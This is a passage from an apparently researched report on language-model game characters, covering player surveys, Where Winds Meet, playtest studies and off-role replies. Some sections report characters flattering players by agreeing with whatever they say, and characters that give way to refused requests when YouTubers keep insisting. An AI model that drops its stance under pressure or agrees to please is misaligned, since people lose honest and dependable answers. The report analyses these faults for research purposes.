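Carless also asked players which uses of AI they would accept. Of the 2,100 answers he could analyse, partly with Anthropic's Claude, about 51% accepted some uses and rejected others. Players most often accepted AI for programming, with about 239 mentions, followed by prototypes and placeholder art, with 119. One player accepted AI for support tasks but "not for replacing human creativity". Carless did not ask separately about characters. Quantic Foundry found a similar divide, with half of its respondents positive or neutral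 about AI that adjusts a game's difficulty, far more than about AI for dialogue.

Sales might be better evidence than stated attitudes. Sarnowski reports an analysis by Ross Burton of Game Oracle in which Steam games that disclosed AI sold about half as many copies as games that didn't. However, developers with little money may be more likely to use AI and less able to advertise, which would produce a gap even if no buyer read the disclosure. The comparison also covers every kind of AI content, so it can't show how talking AI characters affect sales.

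### The reception of Where Winds Meet

A very large audience has tried the chatbot characters in Where Winds Meet, but the game's Steam rating is a poor guide to what players thought of them. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* reported a "mixed" rating twelve hours after the worldwide launch, when players were complaining about technical problems, a long tutorial and cutscenes they couldn't skip. The rating then rose to "mostly positive" because people liked the combat and the look of the world.

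Comments on social media are more specific, though they come from people who felt strongly enough to post. One player spent "so much time rapping with the drunk guy". Another, who tried to turn a cook vegan and devised an advertising strategy for a woodcutter, thought the combat was bad and the conversations were the most fun in the game. De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, agreed that the chatbots were among the game's best features, though he could only get them to repeat a few set lines when he tried them before launch.

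A lot of the fun came from tricking the characters. PC Gamer described a player who convinced Zhao Dali, a guard, that the guard had fathered a child. According to Gamepressure, the player went on to demand child support, announced that the child had died and planned to tell him that he was a character in a video game. A scripted character can't be fooled like this, so the joke depends on the language model. But players who enjoy breaking a character may not want one like him in a story they care about, and they may tire of the joke.

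Other players wanted AI characters for their own sake. Mein-MMO's *While everyone is discussing AI in games, a new role-playing hit delights* quotes one who had wished for such a feature since their first online role-playing game. A 40-year-old hobby artist who commented on Quantic Foundry's survey hoped that generative AI would let small and medium-sized studios make branching stories that would otherwise take them too long to write. She was much more suspicious of big studios, which she thought already lacked creative vision and would only produce more of the same. In an experiment by Hsu and colleagues, players most often named freedom as an advantage (90 of 130), and their most common complaint was that talking took time and effort (33).

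The most detailed complaint comes from Pete Leavitt, in RPGFan's *Why We Don't Want LLMs in RPGs*. Leavitt admits he wasn't in a charitable mood when he approached Zhao Dali, a chatbot character who was lamenting that he had no wife and so nobody to train for. Leavitt was charmed at first and almost felt sorry for him. But when he tried to leave for a martial arts tournament ten feet away, Zhao Dali asked what kind of tournament it was, offered advice and asked twice why he was in such a hurry. Leavitt eventually closed the chat window. He also disliked how the chatbot described its own gestures in the text, and concluded that Zhao Dali wasn't a convincing character.

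PCGamesN's own previewer had noticed an "oddly specific yet hollow tone" in a similar conversation. Both critics were reacting to a character whose whole personality is a single sorrow, which the writers had put in his persona prompt. A player who wants a joke can enjoy five minutes with him, but one who wants to get to know him soon finds little beyond that sorrow.

Many of the players on Reddit whom Gamepressure describes accepted AI that makes a game more immersive or personal but objected to AI that only cuts costs. Some called chatbots a lazy substitute for developing a character. GamingBolt's writer doubted that the chatbots would be as interesting if they took over the story or took work away from writers.

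### The study in which 95% of players enjoyed the characters

In March 2026, University of Bristol researchers presented much more favourable results at GDC. *What Good Are AI NPCs?* (2026) covers 68 sessions in which people played games by the studio Meaning Machine and filled in established questionnaires on engagement and satisfaction. Enjoyment was 95%, and 97% found the game rewarding. The researchers also interviewed players, read their game logs and had them think aloud as they played. Players took on a range of roles and said they wanted to spend more time with the game.

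Bristol Digital Game Lab held playtests in spring 2025. More than 100 people signed up, and the full study had 122 sessions. One of the games was Dead Meat, a murder mystery in which the player can question a suspect about anything, by voice or keyboard. The lab's *Recap* (2025) mentions players who might move the story into space or play the Devil.

A press release reproduced in Film Television Auditions' *New Study Challenges Industry Skepticism Around AI NPCs* calls the study independent. According to the lab's account, Meaning Machine led the wider project in collaboration with the university, with funding from the MyWorld programme. Two Bristol academics, Chris Bevan and Richard Cole, ran the study. Their figures may well be accurate, but they were testing Meaning Machine's technology, so the company had an obvious interest in favourable results.

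PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy* raised a more serious problem with who took part. The players appeared to have known about the AI before they rated the game, so they presumably had no objection to it in principle. Players who would refuse such a game wouldn't have been there to give it a low score. It is uncertain how much the volunteers knew when they signed up, and one of the lab's own questions was whether players recognised their conversation partner as AI.

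Suppose, as an extreme case, that only the 15% of players who aren't negative about generative AI would volunteer. If 95% of those volunteers enjoyed the game, that would be only 14% of all players. The real share is probably higher, since some people who dislike the idea would enjoy the game if they tried it. Cole rightly says that players in the study were judging AI "in practice, not just in theory", which people answering attitude surveys aren't. But to find out how many sceptics change their minds, researchers would have to recruit people for a detective game without mentioning AI and tell them about it only after they had rated the game.

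Each person played for only 20 minutes, according to PC Gamer, and nobody yet knows how players would respond to a longer session, a limitation noted in the study. The published percentages also come without a comparison to a scripted version of the same mystery. People who volunteer to try an unreleased game tend to enjoy it, so 95% might not be unusual. The least flattering result may be the most informative, because it concerns freedom of expression, which is the whole point of Dead Meat. Only 75% felt that the game let them "express themselves or make meaningful choices".

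CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *Meaning Machine* reports that a model trained on the studio Meaning Machine's own dialogue gave good results but was sometimes inconsistent and got stuck in dead-end loops. The studio has since built a system that gives its writers very tight control over what the model may do as it generates each line of a character's dialogue. Co-founder Thomas Keane jokingly calls it "the bully system".

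### Writers and developers

Many game developers share the players' doubts. Lane (2026), in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*, describes a GDC report from November 2026 in which more than half of developers thought generative AI in general had a negative impact on the industry. Use had risen slightly. GamesRadar+ interviewed more than 30 developers who object to the technology for Wood (2026), *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI*, and 25 independent developers for *It creates lesser games*. The interviews help explain why people object, but they can't show how common the objection is.

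Criticism of chatbot characters goes back at least to January 2024, when Nvidia demonstrated a ramen shop whose owner answered visitors' spoken questions. In an article on Readly (2024), Meghna Jayanth, a narrative designer who worked on 80 Days and Thirsty Suitors, was unimpressed by technology that essentially removes the writer. The games researcher Mike Cook called the demo eye-catching but poorly thought out. He asked how a studio could test a character who can talk about anything to make sure it is never harmful or misleading.

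Jayanth's objection doesn't depend on how well the ramen seller spoke. The technology has improved a lot since that demo, so his stilted delivery doesn't show what a studio could build now.

### Which objections a better model could answer

People who say they don't want AI characters may mean that the characters are bad, that no person wrote them, that they take people's jobs or that the studio hid its use of AI. Better technology can address only some of these objections. *Negotiating Legitimacy* (Ghosh, Chakraborty and Mukherjee, 2026) studied Reddit comments on generative AI in games and found, in preliminary results, that people judge its use on moral grounds as well as on how well it works.

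A better model would help most directly with complaints about poor quality. It could make Zhao Dali less hollow and give him more to talk about than his loneliness, but the developers would still have to put the tournament in his prompt before he could bring it up. His refusal to say goodbye might also come from his instructions, which they would then have to change. Cook's worry about testing shrinks as models improve but never quite disappears, because even one harmful reply in a million means 50 a day in a game with 50 million daily exchanges.

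Critics tend to treat two arguments about authorship as one. Leavitt writes that language models could never come up with a new situation for a character, a prediction that a good enough model would disprove. But he also values fiction as a connection with the person who made it, which no improvement in a model's prose would provide. Tighter control by writers, as at Meaning Machine, partly answers this second objection because a person decides who the suspect is and what she is hiding, although the player still reads sentences that nobody wrote.

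A better model could threaten more jobs, because a studio has more reason to replace its writers with a model that writes well. Sarnowski links players' anger to the state of the industry, citing an estimate that about a third of its workers lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. The estimate doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs, but it helps explain why players suspect studios of using AI to replace workers. Whether generated dialogue replaces a writer's work depends largely on what the studio would have done otherwise. No writer could have scripted an advertising strategy for a woodcutter at a player's request, so that conversation replaced nobody's work. Generated lines for a shopkeeper do if a writer would normally have written them, and a studio can reassure players about those lines only by continuing to employ writers.

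Honest labels matter more when generated dialogue is good, because it is harder to spot, but secrecy is otherwise a separate issue from model quality. Where Winds Meet labeled its chatbots in the game, but PCGamesN found no mention of them on its Steam page at launch. Only 17% of Carless's respondents believed that developers fully disclose the AI-generated art and sound in their games. Most developers also want stricter rules. In a GamesIndustry.biz survey covered by PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative*, 88.4% of industry workers wanted Valve to force studios to declare any use of generative AI. One respondent expected the issue to fade because players "will no longer care".

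## What experiments show about player experience

To find out whether players enjoy a language-model character more than a scripted one, researchers need a baseline, which is another version of the game to compare it with. The examples Mian and colleagues give are scripted dialogue trees, older kinds of game AI and copies of the same system with a part removed. Hsu and colleagues compared the language-model version of their campus game with a scripted one. Players of the language-model version felt freer but had to work harder, and they didn't rate the experience higher overall.

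### An experiment with 130 players

Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned players to two versions of a game, with 65 people in each group. One group typed freely to characters that used GPT-4.1-mini, while the other chose from prewritten options and got prewritten replies. Both versions had the same story, tasks and graphics. The players were about 21 years old on average, and all had some experience with games.

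Each player completed seven tasks, from casual chat to designing a picture for the culture week, and rated each on scales from 1 to 7. Four of the questions measured cognitive load by asking about mental effort, time pressure, hard work and setbacks. Load averaged 0.785 points higher in the language-model group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.533 to 1.036. Ratings of the experience during the tasks were almost identical, averaging 0.034 points lower in the language-model group.

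After the last task, players filled in a longer questionnaire.

| Measure | Scripted | Language model | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 | 0.62 |
| Effort of putting things into words | 3.60 | 4.75 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty about how characters will respond | 3.46 | 4.17 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 6.10 | 5.41 | -0.87 |
| Trust that characters understand and reply reliably | 5.85 | 5.47 | -0.41 |
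| Sense of talking to a real, responsive character | 5.40 | 5.48 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 5.74 | 5.45 | -0.29 (not significant) |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 | -0.23 (not significant) |

The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At d = 0.62, the average player in the language-model group felt freer than about 73% of the scripted group, if scores follow a bell curve. Players rated the language-model characters well above the middle of the scale for usability and trust, but rated the scripted characters higher.

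The difference in overall experience has a p-value of .195, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. That doesn't prove they are equal. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported figures, runs from roughly 0.42 points worse to 0.09 points better for the language model, so a large improvement is unlikely in this game, but a moderate loss is still possible.

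The overall score is also a questionable measure of enjoyment. Three of its six questions concern absorption, the other three concern whether players felt capable, performed well and usually knew what to do, and none concerns fun. A menu makes it easier to know what to do, so the score may favour the scripted version. The answers were also only moderately consistent with one another (0.69 on a measure where 0.70 is the usual minimum). However, players also rated during the tasks whether they wanted to keep talking to the character, and those ratings didn't favour the language model either.

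The measured gain in autonomy depends on how the question is worded. After each task, players rated whether they could control the direction or outcome of the conversation through what they said. The language-model group scored only 0.22 points higher, which was not significant (p = .089). The final questionnaire focused more on whether players felt free to express themselves, and the gap there was 0.67 points. Players clearly felt free to say what they wanted, but it is less certain that they felt their words made a difference.

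### How a gain in freedom can disappear

Hsu and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for reasons behind these results. The method asks whether a difference between groups passes through something in between. For example, free conversation may make players feel more autonomous, and players who feel more autonomous may have a better experience. The calculation has two parts:

indirect effect = a × b

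Here a is how much the game version changes the mediating factor, and b is how much overall experience changes with each one-point change in that factor. Three indirect effects on experience were significant. The values of b below were estimated by dividing each indirect effect by the gap between the groups. They are approximate because the original analysis also adjusted for other differences between players.

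| What changed | Gap between groups (a) | Experience per point (b) | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.67 | about 0.24 | +0.159 |
| Trust | -0.38 | about 0.52 | -0.195 |
| Usability | -0.68 | about 0.58 | -0.400 |

Players' ratings of autonomy rose about as much as their ratings of usability fell. But a one-point difference in usability was associated with more than twice as large a difference in overall experience as a one-point difference in autonomy, so the loss outweighed the gain. The three indirect effects shouldn't be added together, because the equation handles one at a time and the effects overlap. For example, a player may rate both usability and trust lower when a character misunderstands a question.

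Random assignment determined which version people played, but not how usable they found it. A player in a good mood might rate everything highly, so usability and experience ratings would rise together even if neither affected the other. Some of the questions are also similar, such as the usability question about quickly knowing how to communicate with characters and the experience question about avoiding long periods of not knowing what to do. The figure of -0.400 therefore probably overstates the effect of better usability, though its direction is plausible.

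The same method showed two significant indirect effects that raised cognitive load, one of 0.241 through the effort of putting things into words and one of 0.082 through uncertainty about the response. A model that understood players more reliably could reduce the uncertainty, but it would do less to reduce the effort, because players have to think of something to say before the model can respond. Fourteen of the 65 people who had played with the language model asked for prompts and guidance, such as example phrases.

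Players' written comments about freedom and effort fit these results, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Hsu and colleagues asked all 130 participants about both kinds of conversation, so half of those who commented on free conversation had to imagine what it was like.

### Which tasks suited free conversation

Cognitive load was higher with the language model in all seven tasks, but the size of the gap varied. The last two columns show how many of the 65 players in the language-model group picked each task as the best or worst fit for free conversation.

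| Task | Load, scripted | Load, language model | Gap | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 3.25 | 3.83 | 0.58 | 17 | 2 |
| Making a friend | 3.25 | 4.16 | 0.91 | 16 | 3 |
| Taking and delivering errands | 4.46 | 5.06 | 0.60 | 4 | 13 |
| Placing boxes with a character's help | 3.84 | 4.33 | 0.49 | 6 | 18 |
| Finding a missing key | 5.20 | 5.57 | 0.37 | 9 | 13 |
| Getting a budget approved | 5.25 | 5.69 | 0.43 | 12 | 9 |
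| Designing a promotional picture | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 | 1 | 7 |

The picture task accounts for much of the difference in load between the two versions. Without it, the average gap falls from 0.78 to 0.56. It was the easiest task in the scripted version, but 21 players called it the worst fit for a menu, most often because it limited their creativity or lacked challenge. Some of the extra load in the language-model version came from having a real creative task to do. Both groups rated the experience 5.13 on average.

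Everyone did the tasks in the same order, starting with casual chat and ending with the picture. By then, the language-model group had already completed six tasks by typing and may have been tired of typing. Comparing the groups on a single task is still fair, but differences between tasks may partly reflect fatigue or practice.

Players thought free conversation suited casual chat because it felt relaxed and everyday, and friendship because it helped them connect emotionally. More than half of the players who called placing boxes the worst fit said a few simple instructions would be enough. A command such as "put that one on the left" is quicker to pick from a menu than to compose.

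The results for creative work are harder to interpret. Hsu and colleagues recommend language-model characters for creating things together, but only one of the 65 players who had tried this chose the picture task as the best fit. Players with scripted characters complained about limited creativity, which supports the recommendation, but the heavy load and the failure to improve player experience count against it. A mix of suggestions and free typing might work better, though the experiment didn't test one.

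Players were also divided over whether persuasion works better through a menu or free conversation. In the scripted group, 15 players thought the budget negotiation was the part best suited to a menu, while 12 in the language-model group thought it was the part best suited to free conversation. Each group was judging only the method it had used. Both groups named the negotiation more than any other moment when asked when they most felt they were dealing with a real character (19 scripted players and 17 language-model players). A well-written negotiation can evidently create that feeling without a language model.

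### Typing, speaking and choosing from a menu

The experiment changed two things at once. Players in the language-model group typed their own words and also read generated replies, so the results can't show which of these caused the extra load, the drop in usability or the gain in autonomy. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this. Separating the two would require four versions:

| | Written replies | Generated replies |
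|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses from a menu** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Player types freely** | Not tested | Tested |

For a smaller experiment, described in *A Voice-Controlled Dialogue System for NPC Interaction using Large Language Models*, Wevelsiep, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a game in which the player helps a character named Felix look for a missing key. The screen shows short options such as "Ask for more information", and players express them aloud in their own words. A language model matches what they say to an option, and Felix gives the reply that the writers prepared for it.

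Fourteen people played the game once by voice and once by clicking, in varying order, and then compared the two methods on a scale where 4 meant no difference. They enjoyed the voice version more (5.43) and felt freer to express themselves (5.07), but they found it harder to use (3.07). They rated immersion only slightly better with voice (4.36). The program chose the right option about 90% of the time, partly because many players used wording close to the text on the screen.

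Players felt freer and worked harder even though the model wrote none of Felix's lines. At least part of the pattern in the campus experiment therefore probably comes from players putting their thoughts into words. The evidence is limited because the group was small and included friends of the researchers. Its members also spoke instead of typing and could see the options the whole time. They had less freedom than the campus players but also less to invent.

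*Exploring Presence in Interactions with LLM-Driven NPCs* (Christiansen, Hollensberg and colleagues, 2024) compared speech with dialogue boxes in a virtual reality murder mystery whose suspects ran on a language model. Players felt more immersed when they could speak, but they also found speaking overwhelming, while they found the dialogue-box version more challenging. Their sense of being with another person was similar in both versions, as it was on the virtual campus.

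Slow replies also frustrated players in the murder mystery. Models have become faster since 2024, but waiting is still a problem in virtual reality. *Wait for It* (2026) describes silences of two to four seconds as common with models that run on remote servers, and long enough to break the sense of being with someone. Speech may feel immersive partly because it resembles a real conversation, which also makes a long silence more noticeable than in a text box.

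*Investigating Player Preferences for NPC Interaction in Video Games* (Kleibl, 2024) compared speaking, typing and choosing fixed lines as ways to talk to a character named Olaf. Speaking and typing both led to higher engagement and satisfaction than the fixed lines. Players liked speech for its realism and typing for its precision. They found the fixed lines restrictive, but good for keeping the story coherent.

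Several differences could explain why Olaf's players preferred free conversation while the campus players showed no such preference. The campus game kept giving players tasks, which makes slow or uncertain communication more annoying. Each campus player also tried only one method, so those with menus couldn't compare them with free conversation. Olaf was a single character, and the outside service that ran him changed during the study, so players may have met different versions of him.

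### Casual players and Quest of Aivengarde

*Talking to NPCs* (Rimer, Ploug and colleagues, 2025) describes Quest of Aivengarde, a role-playing game built to compare four kinds of dialogue in the same world, with the same story and challenges. The static version uses a dialogue tree, and the other three use increasing amounts of generated text. In the rephrased version, a model rewords written dialogue, while the last two versions use hybrid and fully open-ended dialogue.

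Comparing three versions of the same character can help show whether players want fresher wording or the freedom to bring up their own subjects. For example, a static ferryman always asks for his ten coins in the same words, while a rephrased version varies the wording. In an open-ended version, the player can haggle or ask whether a thief crossed last night.

*Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* (Ploug, Rimer and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of the four versions with 64 people. Open-ended dialogue led to significantly longer conversations and higher overall engagement, and players praised it in the survey as immersive and natural. The benefit was greater for casual players than for experienced ones.

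The fully open version was the most engaging, which is evidence against the idea that a hybrid is always the best compromise. But designers also care about keeping the story on track, and a hybrid could still be better at that. *Quest of Aivengarde* (2026), which presents the full evaluation, discusses this trade-off between narrative control and freedom. It also has 64 participants and reaches nearly the same conclusion about casual players. Because it builds on the pilot, the two papers are best treated as one piece of evidence.

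Longer conversations are also an ambiguous sign. A player may keep talking because the character is fascinating or because it hasn't understood the question, and typing a sentence takes longer than clicking on one. The engagement ratings and favourable comments suggest that players generally enjoyed the extra time.

There are plausible reasons why casual players would benefit more, though nobody has tested them directly. People who have played many role-playing games can get through a dialogue tree quickly, so they may see a long chat as a delay. Casual players have less practice with dialogue trees, so they lose less when free conversation replaces them, and they already know how to talk.

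Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, found no robust links between players' experience and how often they played, their preferred types of game, their skill with AI, their typing, their shyness or their personality. Extraverts and people prone to anxiety seemed to feel a higher load, but both links disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This correction is needed because in 20 tests of things that make no difference, about one will look significant by chance.

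The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Hsu and colleagues looked for individual differences only among the 65 people who used the language model, so they could check whether some players found it harder than others, but not whether some benefited more than others from having it instead of a menu. Suppose casual players rate scripted dialogue 5.0 and free conversation 5.6, while experienced players rate both 5.6. Free conversation improves the ratings of casual players only, but both groups rate it the same. Researchers can detect this difference in benefit by comparing several versions, as in Aivengarde.

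The campus experiment also had few casual players. In the language-model group, 13 people said they played occasionally and none said they hardly played. A sample of 65 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.34, and a lower chance after the correction, so the experiment could easily miss a weaker one.

The Aivengarde result may rest on very small groups. If each person played only one version, each version had about 16 players, perhaps eight casual and eight experienced. Two or three unusually talkative people could have a large effect on a group that small. The claim about casual players is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is too weak a basis for a studio to choose its dialogue system.

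### GPT-4 against the writers of Disco Elysium

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote the scripted lines themselves for small test games. Players may prefer a language model's dialogue to those lines more readily than they would prefer it to a good professional writer's work. *A Framework for Exploring Player Perceptions of LLM-Generated Dialogue* (Akoury, Yang and Iyyer, 2023) set a much higher standard by using Disco Elysium, a detective game with about 1.1 million words of dialogue and some of the best reviews of any PC game.

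Akoury and colleagues tested the lines in the player's menu, while the other characters kept their original dialogue. Disco Elysium often has several versions of a line for different situations. For example, if the player has been acting as a communist, the detective can tell a suspect that he can confide in "a comrade" instead of "me". The researchers hid one version, gave GPT-4 the others and the relevant game state, and asked it to write the missing line.

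The participants were 28 fans recruited on Reddit, all of whom had finished the game at least once. They played through a conversation on a web page that imitated the game's dialogue system. Whenever a generated line was available, they saw it and the original side by side, without labels, and picked the one that better suited their goals. They then read what came next and could change their minds.

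The fans preferred the human line in 702 of 1,158 choices (61%). Among lines that at least three people judged, a majority preferred the human version 64% of the time and GPT-4's version 23% of the time, and the rest were ties. The human lines led most on how well they followed the conversation and how much sense they made. GPT-4's lines came closer on how interesting they were, and were slightly ahead on specific detail.

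Some of GPT-4's mistakes were small. In one line, the detective said "I" where the original had "we", which left out his partner, Kim, who was standing beside him. Six players preferred the original, but two liked the generated version because it suited the mood they wanted. In another scene, the original option was to pick up a gun from the sand, but GPT-4 had the detective ask the suspect's permission to examine it. One player thought the question made no sense because the man had thrown the gun away. Another liked it as passive aggression.

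The test favoured the human writers in two ways. Fans had played for an average of 83 hours and may have recognised some of the original lines. The next line was also always the one written to follow the human version. For 32% of GPT-4's lines, at least one player judged the line illogical after seeing what came next, but a good line can seem illogical when the reply was written for a different one. A game that generates dialogue live could fit the reply to the line.

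However, GPT-4's task was easier than that of a language-model character. It only had to adapt one line, with several human-written versions as a guide, and nobody could ask it anything unexpected.

The 61% result dates from 2023, and GPT-4 has since had several generations of successors, so the figure can't be used to compare today's models with professional writers. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about who is in the room, but whether it would also match the game's style is harder to predict. The method is still useful because asking fans to compare two lines in context tests the writing more directly than asking whether they enjoyed a whole game.

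### Small samples, short sessions and different scales

The experiments are hard to combine because they measured different things in different ways.

| Experiment | Players | What differed | Result for the freer or generated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 130 | Menu and written replies, or typing and generated replies | More freedom, more effort, no clear change in overall experience |
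| Ploug and colleagues | 64 | Four mixtures of written and generated dialogue | Longer conversations and more engagement |
| Wevelsiep and colleagues | 14 | Clicking or speaking, with written replies | More enjoyment and freedom, harder to use |
| Akoury and colleagues | 28 | A human or generated line in the player's menu | Players chose it 39% of the time |

Similar scores can measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Campus players gave the language-model version 5.41 for usability, meaning they found it fairly easy to use, though less so than the menu. Felix's players gave 5.43 for enjoyment on a comparative scale, meaning they preferred speaking to clicking.

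*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* compared tightly and loosely worded instructions for the characters in its detective game and found no reliable difference in players' experience. The experiment had only ten players, so it could have missed any but a very large difference.

Most of the experiments also relied on a single visit, so they captured first impressions. The load may fall with practice as people who have never typed to a game character learn what works, but the novelty may also wear off. A study lasting several weeks could measure both effects and would be closer to how people play role-playing games, which often take dozens of hours to finish.

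Results about language models age quickly, and a recent paper may have tested an older model. *Dialogs with GenAI NPCs* (Zargham, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) reported that players of a virtual reality game enjoyed speaking freely but lost immersion when characters gave wrong or empty replies. A thesis by Tonini (2024) appears to describe the same study, so the characters probably ran on a model at least two years old.

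Trust and usability should improve with newer models as characters misunderstand fewer messages, and Hsu and colleagues warn that their results on both may be specific to GPT-4.1-mini. Players will still have to put effort into thinking of things to say.

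## Off-topic replies and characters who leave their role

Hanna, the innkeeper with the stolen ring, lives in a village without electricity. If a player asks her how a battery works, a correct explanation would be harmless but wrong for the scene. A reply is off-role when the character wouldn't know it, wouldn't put it that way or wouldn't say it yet, as when a murderer confesses too early.

Alpi's *Conversational Non-Player Characters* uses the broader term "derailment," which also covers false claims about the game's world. Hanna's lecture on batteries is a separate problem because it contradicts nothing in the game state, so a fact-checking program would miss it.

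Scripted characters have lapses too. PC Gamer's *This Skyrim mod that makes NPCs AI chatterboxes* recounts how a dragon smashed some fencing near a settlement, and the whole town ignored the dragon and charged at the player with daggers. Developers can reproduce a fault like this and correct the rule behind it. An off-role reply is harder to trace because the model may never generate it again in the same words.

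### Five kinds of off-role reply

The first kind is modern knowledge in a historical setting. A player with a fever asks Hanna for advice, and she says, "Rest, drink plenty and wash your hands, or you'll spread the germs." The model learned from writing of every period, and telling it that Hanna is a medieval innkeeper makes some replies more likely than others but doesn't remove any of that knowledge. A list of banned words would catch "germs" but not "wash your hands, or we'll all have it by Sunday", which contains the same modern idea. Alpi asked characters in an invented fantasy world questions such as where Amsterdam is. Of the 360 answers in which real-world names or facts counted as a mistake, 52 contained them.

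A character may also slip into the voice of a polite assistant. When the player asks why anyone would steal her ring, Hanna replies, "Great question! People steal for several reasons. Would you like me to go through them?" Companies train most chat models to be helpful assistants, and a persona prompt of a few hundred words has to override that training. The student in Hsu and colleagues' campus game has instructions never to mention AI, but she can still sound like a customer service agent.

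Some characters agree with whatever the player says. A player tells Hanna that it is greedy to want the ring back, and she answers, "You're right, I've been selfish. The thief can keep it." People who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Persona prompts often make this worse by describing a character's manner without mentioning what she wants or would refuse to do. Alpi's goblin merchant was never supposed to admit to stealing his goods, but he admitted it in 13 of 180 answers. Only nine of the 180 answers responded to a direct accusation, so at least four of the admissions came without one.

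A reply can be in character and still not help the player. When the player asks how to get into the mill, Hanna says, "These are dark times, traveller. Keep your eyes open and trust your heart." She should know that Corin sells the key, but in cases like this the program usually hasn't sent the model that fact, either because nobody wrote it down or because the search for relevant facts missed it. If the prompt also forbids inventing anything, a vague answer is the safest one the model can give. Relaxing that rule might produce a lead, but possibly to a person who doesn't exist. *A Modular Framework for LLM-Driven NPCs in Skyrim* addresses the missing information by giving a character separate modules for perception, memory and dialogue.

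Finally, a character can drift from the scene because the player did. For example, a player jokes that the mill looks like a spaceship, Hanna plays along, and four turns later she asks for help with the engines. Each joke stays in the recent conversation that the program sends to the model, so the prompt may soon contain more about engines than about the inn.

### What bothered players in Office Whispers

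Zargham and colleagues tested four voiced characters in Office Whispers, a virtual reality game. The player is an office worker who has to talk to a manager, a designer, a maintenance worker and an intern to find a lost laptop before a presentation. In eight of the ten puzzles, only one character knows the solution.

The 48 players, 20 in Canada and 28 in the Netherlands, each had 20 minutes to play the game. They then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews of about seven and a half minutes. They liked the game on the whole, rating it 5.75 out of 7, but described problems with it in the interviews.

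| What players mentioned | Number of players |
|---|---|
| Trouble with speech recognition | 37 |
| Conversations that felt somewhat artificial | 15 |
| Unhelpful stock replies | 14 |
| Incorrect or invented information | 13 |
| Replies that didn't fit the question or the task | 8 |
| Characters who interrupted or wouldn't let them speak | 5 |

The researchers asked general questions about likes and dislikes, so other players may have had the same problems without mentioning them. They also lost two interviews to faulty recordings.

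Stock replies such as "Sorry, I don't know about that!" annoyed more players than out-of-place replies did. One player said that a colleague who talked like this in a real office would get a "screw you". The puzzles made the problem worse, because a player who got a stock reply from the one character with the solution had no reason to ask again. Sixteen players disliked a character for being unhelpful, and twelve chose their favourite for being helpful. The characters also ended every conversation by offering more help, as an AI assistant would, which another player said "made it seem programmed".

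The researchers saw characters abandon their roles completely only a few times, mostly after the speech recogniser had misheard the player. In one case it turned "clips" and "mailing" into "ships" and "sailing". From then on, the character treated the player as a ship's captain, made pirate jokes and said "Good luck on the office seas!" Typed input would have avoided the recognition error, but not the character's drift from its role afterwards.

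Some players took errors for personality. Nobody had programmed the characters to lie, but three players chose a favourite because the character lied or hid things, and one said that being lied to "just felt more human". Five others disliked a character who seemed dishonest. Another player kept asking, "Did he lie? Did he not lie?" Players get stuck like this when they can't check what they hear, so a mystery can benefit from errors that pass for personality only if players have some way to check.

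Zargham and colleagues built the game between May and July 2023 on a commercial platform from Inworld, which didn't disclose which speech recogniser it used or let them configure it. They also didn't separately measure how speech errors, delays and the model's mistakes affected players' opinions of the characters. Speech recognition and language models have improved since, so these problems should now be less common, except for empty answers caused by missing information.

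### Mantella players in Skyrim

Unlike the Skyrim characters that players talk to through the Mantella add-on, the characters in Office Whispers were designed for free conversation. In *LLM-Powered NPCs*, Trukhin, Isaksson and Palosaari Eladhari (2026) observed and interviewed its players. Conversations were more natural than scripted ones, and characters developed distinct personalities. Players also had a stronger sense of agency and more reason to replay the game. However, replies could be slow or incoherent, and the researchers concluded that the characters need clear guardrails to stay consistent with the story.

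For *Modding Skyrim with Generative AI*, Paz, Freitas and Rolim (2025) watched 457 minutes of Mantella footage across 24 YouTube videos. Characters in Skyrim's medieval world talked about modern footballers and acknowledged that they were AI. Missing information about the scene probably doesn't explain this, because Mantella gives the model the player's location, the weather and the inventory. The footballers must have come from the model's training or from the player.

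Some of the YouTubers also found that a character who refused something would often agree if they kept insisting. These videos show that such behavior is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because the researchers mostly picked videos with more than 100,000 views. A video of a character who stays on topic is unlikely to attract that many.

### Whether stricter instructions help

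Adding more rules to the persona prompt may not keep a character in role. In Alpi's thesis, three models played a scholar, a goblin and a zombie, each with short, medium and long instructions, and answered the same 20 questions every time. Alpi counted 226 deviations with the short instructions, 292 with the medium ones and 355 with the long ones, which ran to more than 1,100 tokens.

However, part of this increase comes from how Alpi counted. Some rules appeared only in certain versions of the instructions, so characters given other versions couldn't break them. A rule about speaking in rhyme, for example, applied to only 120 of the 540 answers, and the models broke it in 59 of those. The most common fault, in 307 answers, was exceeding a 50-word limit, which ordinary code can check.

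The choice of model mattered much more than the length of the instructions. GPT-4 produced 24 deviations in 180 answers, while two smaller models from Meta's Llama 2 family produced 368 and 481. All three models date from 2023, and current models follow instructions much better. Two of the five conversations were deliberate attempts to make the characters deviate, so even GPT-4's figure is probably too high for ordinary play.

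Alpi tested answers without players, but Vanessa Figueiredo and David Elumeze questioned players for *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (October 2025). They used a detective game in which the player is applying for a job. An interviewer assigns the case and judges the player's reasoning. The suspects are Sarah, who committed the murder, and her lover Mark, who has falsely confessed to it. All three characters ran on GPT-4o.

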